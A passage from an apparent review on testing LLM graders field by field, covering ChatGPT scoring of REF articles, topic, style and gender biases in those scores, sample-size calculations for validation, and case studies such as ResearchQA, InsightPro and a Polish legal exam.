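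The REF treats psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience as one field, but for testing a grader they form at least two. A psychology department can't tell from the 0.78 figure whether ChatGPT can distinguish a good interview study from a weak one. It would need expert scores for interview studies alone.

In clinical medicine, a similar preference may have had the opposite effect. Thelwall and Yaghi first checked for a mistake by drawing a partly new sample of 200 articles, which gave almost the same result. They then restored the section headings they had removed from the abstracts, but the correlation rose only from −0.12 to −0.035.

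In *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) extended the test to all the clinical medicine articles except those with short abstracts and found a positive correlation. The earlier negative result came from the unusual specialities of the few departments in the small sample. Redrawing the sample could not reveal this because the new articles also came only from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring departments.

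Thelwall and colleagues also found that ChatGPT 4o-mini gave relatively high scores to theoretical biology, such as genetics, and relatively low scores to clinical studies with patients. They suggest that biology papers explicitly claim originality, whereas research on patients is more cautious and is meant to produce robust results and benefits to society. If the top departments in the small sample did more research on patients than the bottom ones, this difference in scores alone could have made the correlation negative.

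The highest and lowest correlations among the 34 fields may therefore have the same cause. Someone relying on the small samples might have trusted ChatGPT too much in psychology and ruled it out too quickly in clinical medicine. Other fields could have the same problem, since articles from a few departments may not represent the whole field.

### The full set of articles

*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) largely removed the sampling problem by scoring 107,212 REF articles, leaving out only the tenth with the shortest abstracts in each field. ChatGPT 4o and the smaller 4o-mini each scored every article five times. ChatGPT 4o's average scores correlated positively with the departmental averages in 33 of the 34 fields, and the correlation was statistically significant in 31. It was not positive in Classics, but the sample there was small and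 the margin of error includes positive values.

With all fields pooled, the correlation was 0.420 for ChatGPT 4o, 0.416 for 4o-mini and 0.444 for the two combined. These figures also reflect differences between fields, so they do not show what to expect within any one field. In the field that contains media studies and library science, for example, the correlation was only about 0.2.

Evaluators already use citations to support expert judgment, so citation counts are a useful standard of comparison. Adjusted for field and year, they had a correlation of only 0.223 across all fields. ChatGPT 4o had the higher correlation in 26 fields when the citation data dated from 2021, and in 21 when articles had until late 2024 to collect citations. Physics was the only field where citations were clearly better.

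Thelwall also compared each field's correlation with its theoretical maximum, this time calculated from the real article scores before they were deleted. The results ranged from weak to strong, and in one field ChatGPT's correlation exceeded the maximum. As the two-department example shows, this can happen when a grader responds to something other than quality that a department's articles share. Thelwall concludes that the assumption of no bias is false in at least that field. Correlations also differed widely between similar fields, which he takes as another sign of bias.

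ChatGPT might also have learned the REF results during training, because the departmental scores are public. To use them, it would have had to identify an article's department from the title and abstract, then find that department's results in a different part of the REF website. Thelwall thinks this is unlikely, and the reports he read never mentioned a university or department. But he can't rule it out, so he calls it the study's most important limitation.

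### Private ratings and full texts

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using ratings that had never been public. The information school at Sheffield had rated its own staff's articles to prepare for the REF, and 58 of those articles were available for the study. ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times. The scores from every combination of model and input correlated positively with the school's ratings, and all but one of the correlations were statistically significant.

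Language models can therefore predict some expert ratings that they cannot have seen. But all 58 articles were in information science, where the correlation in the full REF data was weak. The study does not show how much of the stronger correlations in other fields might come from the models having seen the public results.

The results for the school's articles also show why these studies rely on rank correlation. Given the articles as PDF files, Gemini gave three stars in 1,657 of 1,740 runs, or 95.2%. ChatGPT used more of the scale, but with the full text, its average for an article never fell below 2.89. A three-star score from either model is therefore of little use by itself, and it is more informative to check whether an article's average is slightly above or below the averages of similar articles.

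Scores based on the full text were not clearly more accurate than scores based on the title and abstract alone. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models guess the quality of an article instead of evaluating it. When ChatGPT had only the abstract, it sometimes criticised a paper for leaving out details of the sample and methods that were in the full text. The human reviewers made more specific points. In one case they judged that a study's results would matter only locally, while Gemini praised the study's "international excellence".

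An abstract states the author's claims about the research but gives readers little way to check them. ChatGPT's scores can still agree with the experts' in fields where strong claims usually go with strong research. They are likely to agree less in fields where good researchers make modest claims, or where an abstract can't convey what makes the work good. This may be one reason for the weak correlations in the humanities, although none of these studies tests it directly.

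Other language models have much the same ability. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) tested models on 2,780 REF articles from six health and life science fields. Medium-sized downloadable models, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, did about as well as ChatGPT 4o-mini. Averaging five scores worked better than using one in all 16 comparisons. Models that reason before answering had no clear advantage, and Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest this is because an abstract contains too little to reason about. In physics, reasoning usually did help judges when they checked reports against detailed criteria.

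They also compared the models with scores that Thelwall had given to every article. Unlike the departmental averages, these scores apply to single articles, but Thelwall is not an expert in any of the six fields, so they are a weaker check than the specialists' lost scores would have been.

### Fields, topics and styles that score higher

REF articles are a selection of each department's best work, so they do not show how ChatGPT scores ordinary articles. Thelwall and Kurt (2025), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 117,650 articles from journals around the world, covering 26 fields and five years between 2003 and 2023. In each of the five years, biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had higher average scores than every other field. Veterinary science had the lowest average overall. Biochemistry and veterinary science had the same scoring instructions, so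 the wording does not explain the difference.

A high average score does not show that the grader ranks a field's articles well. Mathematics had one of the highest averages here, but it had the weakest correlation of any physical science in Thelwall and Yaghi's samples. A high average also does not prove that the grader is lenient, because Thelwall and Kurt had no expert scores and biochemists may publish better papers than vets do. Thelwall and Kurt argue that there is no objective way to compare quality between fields, so evaluators should expect similar averages and compare each article with others from its own field and year.

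The year matters because the average score was higher in 2023 than in 2003 in all 26 fields. Changes in authors' countries or abstract length did not explain the rise. Research may have improved, or a model trained on later work may rate ideas that were new in 2003 as less original.

Scores also differ between topics within a field. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) used two downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 27B, to score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. He split the articles into higher- and lower-scoring halves and compared the words in their titles and abstracts. The table gives some results for gpt-oss-120b.

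| Word | Share of higher-scoring articles | Share of lower-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Some journals are more selective than others, which could produce such a pattern without any bias. But similar differences also appeared within individual journals. In six of the 15 journals, for example, "patients" was significantly more common in the lower-scoring articles.

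Experts might agree with these scores, since earlier work on the REF found that they also tended to give lower scores to research based on patients, surveys or education. Thelwall therefore compares the two models with each other. Relative to Gemma, gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to research on viruses and lower scores to research on machine learning. They can't both match the experts on these topics, so at least one must be biased, but he can't tell which without expert scores. He warns that a health faculty that used such scores to choose between job candidates might appoint more virus researchers and fewer survey researchers.

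Writing style may also matter. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, used word and sentence length to measure how hard 99,277 REF abstracts were to read. Harder abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields. They were associated with higher departmental averages in only nine fields, and with lower averages in six, including politics, education and several humanities subjects.

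Part of this contrast arises because the scores are departmental averages, which weaken any correlation with the experts' scores. Averaging alone would not turn a positive correlation negative, so the six fields with negative correlations are better evidence that ChatGPT and the experts respond differently to difficult prose.

Longer abstracts tended to get lower ChatGPT scores in clinical medicine (a correlation of −0.311) but higher scores in history (0.218). Medical journals often impose strict word limits and fixed headings, so a short abstract there may reflect the journal's rules more than the author's choices.

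Abstracts that claim novelty also tend to score higher. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall searched REF abstracts for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach" and found at least one in 17.5% of them. Those abstracts scored about 0.1 stars higher on average. To compare ChatGPT with the experts, they ranked the articles in each field by ChatGPT's score and separately by departmental average. Articles with a novelty phrase ranked higher by ChatGPT's score than by departmental average in 33 of the 34 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 26.

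Researchers who do original work have good reason to call it new, so these results do not prove that the phrases themselves raise scores. Experiments that change only the wording are better evidence. Kousha and Thelwall review several small ones in which LLM reviewers gave papers higher ratings after their abstracts were rewritten, although the research was the same. Most of these papers came from machine learning and related subjects, so the size of the effect in other fields is unknown.

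Scoring differences between topics or methods can also lead to scoring differences between groups of people. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, compared the same two rankings for 89,744 REF articles. ChatGPT was not given the authors' names. Its ranking favoured articles with male first authors in 23 fields and those with female first authors in 11. Most differences were small. They were statistically significant in 11 of the fields favouring men and in two of those favouring women (clinical medicine and area studies).

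Difficult writing does not seem to explain the pattern, because women's abstracts were, if anything, slightly harder to read in most fields. Kousha and Thelwall think topics and methods are a more likely cause, since women in some fields do more interviews and other qualitative research. Comparing each article only with others in its field would not remove such a difference, because the difference arises within fields.

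## How to test a grader separately in each field

A grader used in five fields needs a separate test in each, using work scored by experts in that field. Many doubts about existing results come from how researchers designed the tests. For example, PRBench reports a single kappa for finance and law combined, and VerifyBench seems to have tested far fewer biology answers than its description suggests. Researchers can easily avoid such problems when they design a test, but often can't fix them afterwards.

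### Choosing the decision, the fields and the sample

The first step is to name the decision the scores will inform, because that determines what to check. A school that wants to know who passed needs correct verdicts near the pass mark. A laboratory choosing between two AI systems needs them ranked correctly, and can use a grader that is equally generous to both. This is also the time to decide what result would be good enough. One possible standard, which is the idea behind the alternative annotator test, is that the grader must do at least as well as one of the experts.

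Experts should check the final result that the decision depends on. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), LLM judges made several small decisions about each response, which together produced one label. Raters checked the final labels because a label could be wrong even when most of the small decisions were right. In ProfBench, by contrast, many wrong verdicts on single criteria hardly changed the total scores.

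The next step is to choose the fields before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, testers may be tempted to merge a field where the grader does badly into a larger one, or to keep splitting fields until a difference appears. A field should be narrow enough that the same experts could mark everything in it. The REF's combined field of psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience is too broad by this standard.

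Within each field, the sample should be drawn at random from the work that the grader will score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of having experts rate whatever items are convenient, without explaining how many were chosen. A better model is *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect research integrity when users word a request in five different ways. Its human check took 200 responses for each wording and reported agreement separately for each. The same design can be used with fields instead of wordings.

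The sample also needs many different tasks. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on two school biology questions about how cells get energy, one involving smoking and the other anaemia. Both questions used the same ten criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the expert on an average of 0.9 criteria per answer for the smoking question and 3.9 for the anaemia question. A test with only one of these questions would have given a misleading estimate of the model's reliability in biology.

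Anyone who adjusts the grader's instructions should use work outside the test sample, since a grader tuned on that sample will look better than it is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely keep the tuning and test samples separate.

### Getting the expert scores

At least two experts from the field should score every item, because one expert's scores can't show how much experts disagree. Even two experts may agree more or less than is typical. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, five experts labelled 135 examples, and on one of the three scores, kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. A team that had hired only two of them could have reported either number as the human agreement level. If money is short, a third and fourth expert can score part of the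 sample.

Each item can get two scores without every rater marking every item. For *EUDAIMONIA*, six people worked in three pairs, and both members of each pair labelled the same 30 responses, which gave 90 responses with two labels each.

The human raters' qualifications also matter. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes a comparison across 20 datasets in which language models' scores correlated better with non-experts' judgments than with experts'. Testing a chemistry grader against the judgments of educated volunteers instead of chemists could therefore make it look better than it is.

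Experts should score the work without seeing the grader's score, each other's scores, or the name of the student or AI system that produced it. An expert who has already seen the grader's 7 is likely to settle near 7, and some of the agreement between them will then come from the expert having seen that score.

### How many items each field needs

The margin of error for a percentage agreement $p$, measured on $n$ items, is roughly

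$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 80% agreement on 100 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 points, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 72% and 88%.

| Items in the field | Margin at 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

Comparing two fields takes more items, because both figures are uncertain. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number needed in each field is

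$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between 80% agreement in one field and 70% in another takes about 290 items per field. If the second field's agreement is 60%, about 80 items per field are enough, but if it is 75%, the test needs about 1,090. Testing ten fields with 290 items each and two experts per item would require 5,800 expert scores, which few projects can afford. A law firm that only wants to know whether a grader is good enough for law doesn't need to compare fields, and 100 legal items may be enough.

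These numbers assume that the verdicts are independent, but verdicts on the same task usually have something in common, such as a badly written question. Suppose 290 verdicts come from ten tasks with 29 criteria each, and verdicts within a task have a correlation of 0.1. The sample then gives only as much information as 290 / (1 + 28 × 0.1), or about 76, independent verdicts. Adding tasks therefore helps much more than adding criteria to existing tasks.

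Comparing many fields also produces false alarms. Ten fields make 45 pairs, and with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each pair, about two will seem to differ even if the grader is equally good in all ten fields. A difference that nobody predicted therefore needs a second sample before anyone acts on it.

The simple formula for the margin is unreliable in small samples. If the grader agrees with the experts on all 12 items in a field, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 76% to 100%. For small tests, Arawjo warns against both the simple formula and bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. The software that accompanies the paper reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items and needs at least 15 human labels to correct a grader's scores.

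If bad work is rare, even a large sample may contain too little of it to measure accurately how well the grader catches it. One test set described by Collot and colleagues had only 83 violations of a safety policy among 1,000 items. One grader caught 76% of the violations, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and correctly cleared 85% of the other items, with a margin of about 2 points. A team can add items that are likely to be bad, but it then needs to record how it chose them, because the sample no longer has the field's normal mix of good and bad work.

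### Why an equally good grader can look worse in one field

A grader may make each kind of error at the same rate in two fields and still get quite different results. One cause is a difference in the share of good work. The following table describes a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9.

| Good work in the field | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Average of sensitivity and specificity |
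|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises. When 95% of the work is good, this grader passes 86% of all the work, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with those pass rates would match 82.4% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or 0.43.

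The lower kappa does reflect a practical problem. Out of 1,000 items in that field, the grader fails 140, and 95 of those are good, so most of the work rejected on the grader's word would be good. But this happens because bad work is rare in the field, and switching to a grader designed for it may not help much.

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports two alternatives to kappa that depend less on the share of good work. The simpler one is twice the agreement rate, minus 1, which gives 0.80 in every row of the table. However, in a field with 95% good work, a program that passed everything would score 0.90, higher than the real grader. It is safer to compare fields by sensitivity and specificity, reported with the numbers of good and bad items used to calculate them.

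For scores on a scale, a narrow range of quality has a similar effect. Suppose a grader's scores correlate at 0.80 with the experts' scores in one field. In a second field, the grader's errors are just as large, but the work varies only half as much in quality. The correlation there will be about 0.55, because errors of the same size now put more items in the wrong order.

In an extreme case from *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of AI-run programming exams, students' code received one score from automated tests and another for quality. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57 on one exercise and 0.02 on the next, where most students had full marks on the tests, so there was little left to rank. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) found the same weakness in multimedia quality assessment, where the correlation between automatic and human ratings changed markedly when the comparison covered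 only part of the quality range. It therefore helps to report the spread of the experts' scores and the average size of the grader's errors beside any correlation.

Fields can also differ in how many answers are partly right. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues had one biology expert mark 152 students' answers to each question, giving one point for each of ten criteria met. The table shows how many criteria three other graders marked differently from the expert on the anaemia question.

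| Expert's score | Second expert | Model trained on 669 students' answers | GPT-5.2, given ten examples per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.18 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.2 graded answers well when they were entirely right or mostly wrong, and badly when they were in between. The second expert was about equally close to the first at every score level. GPT-5.2 would differ from the expert on about 0.4 criteria per answer in a class where half the students scored 0 and half scored 10, but on 2.3 in a class where everyone scored 5. A field with many half-right answers could look hard to grade for this reason alone.

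The study covers only two questions, and its 152 answers are spread over 11 score levels, so there are few answers at each level. The second expert had also gone over the rubric with the first shortly before marking, and two experts who had not done this might have agreed less. In other fields, the grader may be least reliable at a different part of the scale. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which scores emotional-support conversations, LLM judges were least informative about low-scoring conversations. A test should therefore report the grader's agreement at several levels of quality.

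The last cause is disagreement among the experts. Suppose every item has a true verdict and the grader gets 90% of them right in both fields, while the chemists get 95% right and the historians 80%. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the grader will agree with a chemist 86% of the time and with a historian 74% of the time, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the difference in the experts' accuracy.

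Suppose two chemists agree with each other about 90% of the time, and two historians 68%. A grader that is equally accurate in both fields could seem worse than a human in chemistry and better than one in history. *SciIntBench* shows how this can happen in practice. Its human raters agreed with each other least on requests whose purpose was hidden, and the LLM judges also agreed with the humans least on those requests.

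### ResearchQA: 75 fields scored, eight checked

A large benchmark can include far more scoring than checking of those scores. *ResearchQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from VerifyBench's) contains 21,400 research questions based on survey articles in 75 fields. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the questions and a rubric of up to eight items for each. The same model then judged how fully an AI system's answer covered each item, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

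To check the questions, rubrics and judge, the team recruited 31 experts, nearly all of them doctoral students.

| Field | Experts |
|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 15 |
| Computer vision | 6 |
| Biomedicine | 4 |
| Linguistics | 3 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Genetics | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Psychology | 1 |

The numbers add up to 33, so some experts may have covered more than one field. The other 67 fields had no expert. Human agreement can't be measured separately in the three fields that had only one expert each.

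The experts compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. A judge that picked an answer without rubric scores agreed with them 71% of the time, and adding the scores raised this to 74%. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. These figures pool results across fields. Language processing supplied the most data, but even it had only 68 usable expert verdicts. At 74% agreement, that gives a margin of error of about 10 points, as large as the gap between 74% and 84%.

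The only result given by field is that adding the team's final rubrics made the judge more accurate in seven of the eight fields. If rubrics made no difference, at least seven of the eight would improve by luck only about 4% of the time, so this is decent evidence that rubrics help in more than one subject. It doesn't show how accurate the judge is in any field, since a judge can improve at grading genetics and still be poor at it.

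Li and colleagues also used the judge to compare 18 AI systems across seven broad areas. Every system scored lowest or second lowest in the humanities. On average, answers in the physical sciences covered 4.8 percentage points more of the rubric than answers in the humanities did.

All 18 AI systems may know less about the humanities, but the same judge graded them with the same rubrics, so their similar results are not independent evidence of this. If the judge is harsher on history than on physics, or if the history rubrics ask for more obscure points, every system will score lower in history.

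A difference in leniency of 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 4 would be enough to produce the gap of 4.8 percentage points. Over all the checked answers, the judge's average differed from the experts' by 0.11, and the judge rated an item as completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts. Nobody knows whether these differences are the same in the humanities, because none of the eight checked fields is a humanities field, unless linguistics counts.

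The choice of questions may matter too. Li and colleagues removed questions on which experts would probably disagree, using a language model's rating and a cut-off they had checked with language-processing experts. Disputed questions may be more common in history than in physics, and only 362 of the 21,400 questions come from the humanities. The humanities scores are therefore more useful for comparing AI systems on those questions than for comparing the humanities with physics. Explaining the gap between the areas would require historians and other humanities scholars to rate a sample of the same answers.

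Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate all fields equally. Validating 100 items in each of 75 fields, with two experts per item, would have taken 15,000 expert judgments. A user who cares about three of the fields would need only 600.

### InsightPro: six ideas from each domain

Pooling results can also prevent a well-designed check from showing how reliable a grader is in a single field. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proposes ideas for AI research. Two LLM judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored its ideas and those of rival systems in 38 domains. Three experts then scored 72 of the ideas without knowing which system had produced them.

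The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, across six qualities such as novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's scores agree with the experts' about as well as the experts' scores agree with one another.

The 72 ideas came from six systems in 12 domains, so each domain had six ideas. With 72 items, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.72. With six items, the same correlation has an interval of −0.43 to 0.95, which is compatible with a nearly perfect judge and with one that tends to get the order backwards. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is reliable in any one domain. The other 26 of the 38 domains had no expert scores. The check also left out Claude Opus 5.5, although its scores appear throughout the main results.

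The comparison with the experts needs care even as a pooled result. If the human scores were averages of the three experts, a fourth expert of the same standard would have a correlation of about 0.67 with those averages, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation would be slightly lower. But the sample contained only ideas from six of the strongest systems, which probably narrowed the range of quality and lowered every correlation, including the one between experts.

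All 12 domains are branches of AI research. They may be similar enough for a result in one to be a fair guide to the others, but the study gives no reason to expect the same agreement on ideas in chemistry or history.

### Rankings of judges from general benchmarks

A judge that ranks highly on one public benchmark may rank much lower on another, so a high rank is not enough reason to use it in every field. Norman and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges on three general benchmarks and reported that a judge's rank could shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks, though the largest shift by kappa in their results is 15. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench, where the judge has to predict which answer people prefer, to 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. MiniMax M2.7 moved the other way, from 17th to 5th.

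Some of this movement means little, because the scores on MT-Bench are close. The judges ranked 5th and 17th there had kappas of 0.465 and 0.430. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, so differences in rank usually reflect real differences in performance. Two of the newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were near the top on all three benchmarks.

The result shows that a high rank on one kind of judging is weak evidence of a high rank on another. It doesn't measure how much ranks would change between fields such as law and chemistry, because the three benchmarks differ more in task than in academic field. A benchmark can help shorten the list of candidate graders, but those left on the list still need testing on the user's own work.

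### What can be checked without experts

Some faults are visible in the grader's output alone, and checking for them in every field takes little effort. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* for a program that coaches dental hygiene students. Five LLM judges scored 1,200 pieces of feedback on seven qualities. The team first looked for missing scores, scores outside the permitted values and judges that gave everything the same score. One judge, Qwen3.8-27B, went outside the permitted values in 8% of its scores.

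Another check is to give the grader obviously defective work. Of the 1,200 pieces of feedback, 35 reached the length limit, and nearly all of those ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text, so a judge should mark them down for relevance. Four of the five judges did so heavily, but Granite-4.2-30B gave them an average of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for similar feedback that ended normally. A user can run the same test in any field by damaging good answers, for instance by deleting a step from a proof or swapping two dates in a history essay.

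Another simple check is to repeat the grading. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and also reversing the order of the answers if the judge compares two. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict in 7.7% of reversed pairs on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, where its agreement with the correct answers was also much lower. A similarly higher rate in one field would be a good reason to send that field's work to experts first. A low rate is weaker evidence that the judge is accurate, since it can make the same mistake in either order.

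Comparing several judges is also cheap, but the results are harder to interpret. In the dental study, five judges scored the correctness of the same 200 pieces of feedback, and their averages ranged from 0.73 to 0.95. Most of them must therefore be more lenient or harsher than a dental hygienist would be, but the scores alone don't show which ones. Judges that agree may still share a bias, as DeShong and colleagues point out. They plan to finish with a blind comparison against experts, but no dental hygienist has yet graded the feedback.

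## Why a grader does worse in some fields

When a grader really is less reliable in one field, the remedy depends on the cause. A grader that knows too little finance needs an answer key, while one working from loose criteria needs more precise ones. If the experts disagree, no change to the grader can make it agree with all of them. Research points to six causes, but most of the studies cover a single field, so they are better evidence that a cause exists than of how much it contributes to a gap between fields.

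### Missing knowledge

A judge that can't solve a problem often fails to notice that someone else's solution is wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *No Free Labels*, mainly in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions with full reference answers. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a business's accounts for 2023. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and rewrote their reference answers, because 15 of the 40 original answers, written by GPT-4, contained a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

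Six language models each answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses. Each response received three human verdicts, and the professionals who wrote the finance questions judged the responses to them. A response with any error counted as incorrect. The team dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer. The table gives the kappa between three of these judges and the human verdicts, separating questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

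| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance when grading questions they had got wrong themselves. A human-written reference answer removed most of this weakness. With one, even the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one.

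This effect can create a gap between fields because a model's knowledge is uneven. Llama 3.3 70B answered 85% of the mathematics and reasoning questions correctly, but only 46% of the finance questions. If the kappas in the table applied equally to both sets, its average kappa without references would be about 0.54 in mathematics and 0.35 in finance. With human references, the averages would be 0.72 and 0.71. These figures are only a rough guide because kappas can't strictly be averaged, but they suggest that human references could close most of such a gap.

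Researchers can therefore test for missing knowledge by supplying a correct reference and checking whether agreement improves most on questions the judge can't answer. The reference must be correct, because on questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had a kappa of 0.46 without a reference and only 0.21 with one that contained a deliberate error. Kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with answers that GPT-4o had written and humans had verified. Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own, although Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge may then favour responses from the model that wrote the reference.

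These judges date from 2024. Newer ones can answer more finance questions, so they should have this problem less often, but it probably remains on the questions they can't answer.

### Notation, units and equivalent forms

A grader with a correct answer key can still reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the key. *TinyV* (2025) lists mathematical answers that a rule-based checker may wrongly reject. Some differ from the key only in spacing within an equation, or in a plus sign before the infinity symbol.

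The risk of rejecting a correct answer varies by field because some answers can be written in more ways than others. A historical date has only a few forms, but a physics result can appear in different units and an algebraic formula can be rearranged in many ways. *CompassVerifier* (2025) lists cases that a grader should accept, including converted units, a complicated formula that simplifies to the reference answer, and a decrease of 5 written as either 5 or −5.

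A grader that accepts equivalent answers also needs a tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on the task. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) treats two quantities as the same if they match to within 1% after conversion. That would be too loose for ProfBench's pH criterion, which allows a difference of only 0.05, because 1% of 9.05 is about 0.09.

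A grader can also be too lenient. *LLM Context Conditioning and PWP Prompting for Multimodal Validation of Chemical Formulas* (2025) describes exploratory attempts to use language models to find errors in chemical formulas. The models tended to interpret a slightly wrong formula to fit the correct name beside it, which made the error harder to detect. This tolerance is useful in ordinary reading, but in chemistry one wrong subscript can mean a different substance.

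The test needs two kinds of altered answers: correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form, which should still pass, and correct answers with one digit, sign or subscript changed, which should fail. If the rewritten answers fail even though the grader has the reference answer, the problem is notation rather than missing knowledge. Problems with notation may be why the xVerify models rejected so many correct answers in mathematics.

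### Surface quality taken for substance

Fluent, well-organised work can look correct to a grader that doesn't examine its content closely, as an experiment with a Polish legal exam illustrates. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write judgments for the 2025 exam. The official committee marked the judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

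Each cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum mark) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
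| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three texts failed with the committee and passed easily with GPT-4o. The two graders differed most on legal provisions. The texts misapplied some provisions, cited others that don't exist, or merely repeated those named in the case. Even the committee found the texts convincing at first and saw the faults only on a closer reading.

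GPT-4o's marks for style were within a point of the committee's for two of the three texts. Karp and colleagues conclude that it judged surface features more than legal substance. That is plausible, but a generally lenient grader would give much the same marks. GPT-4o gave all three texts between 85 and 90, and it gave Bielik 8 for language where the committee gave 3. It may have come close to the committee on the other two only because their style deserved a high mark. Three texts and one judge are too few to decide between these explanations.

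Other evidence suggests that presentation affects LLM judges. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) cites studies in which they favoured answers that were longer, well formatted or expressed no doubt. In computer architecture, *QuArch* (2025) reports that some small models used relevant-sounding jargon to imitate understanding, and suggests warning the judge about this. Such preferences do little harm in fields where well-presented work is usually correct, but they lower agreement where much of it is wrong. In studies of journal articles, the links between writing style and ChatGPT's scores also varied by field.

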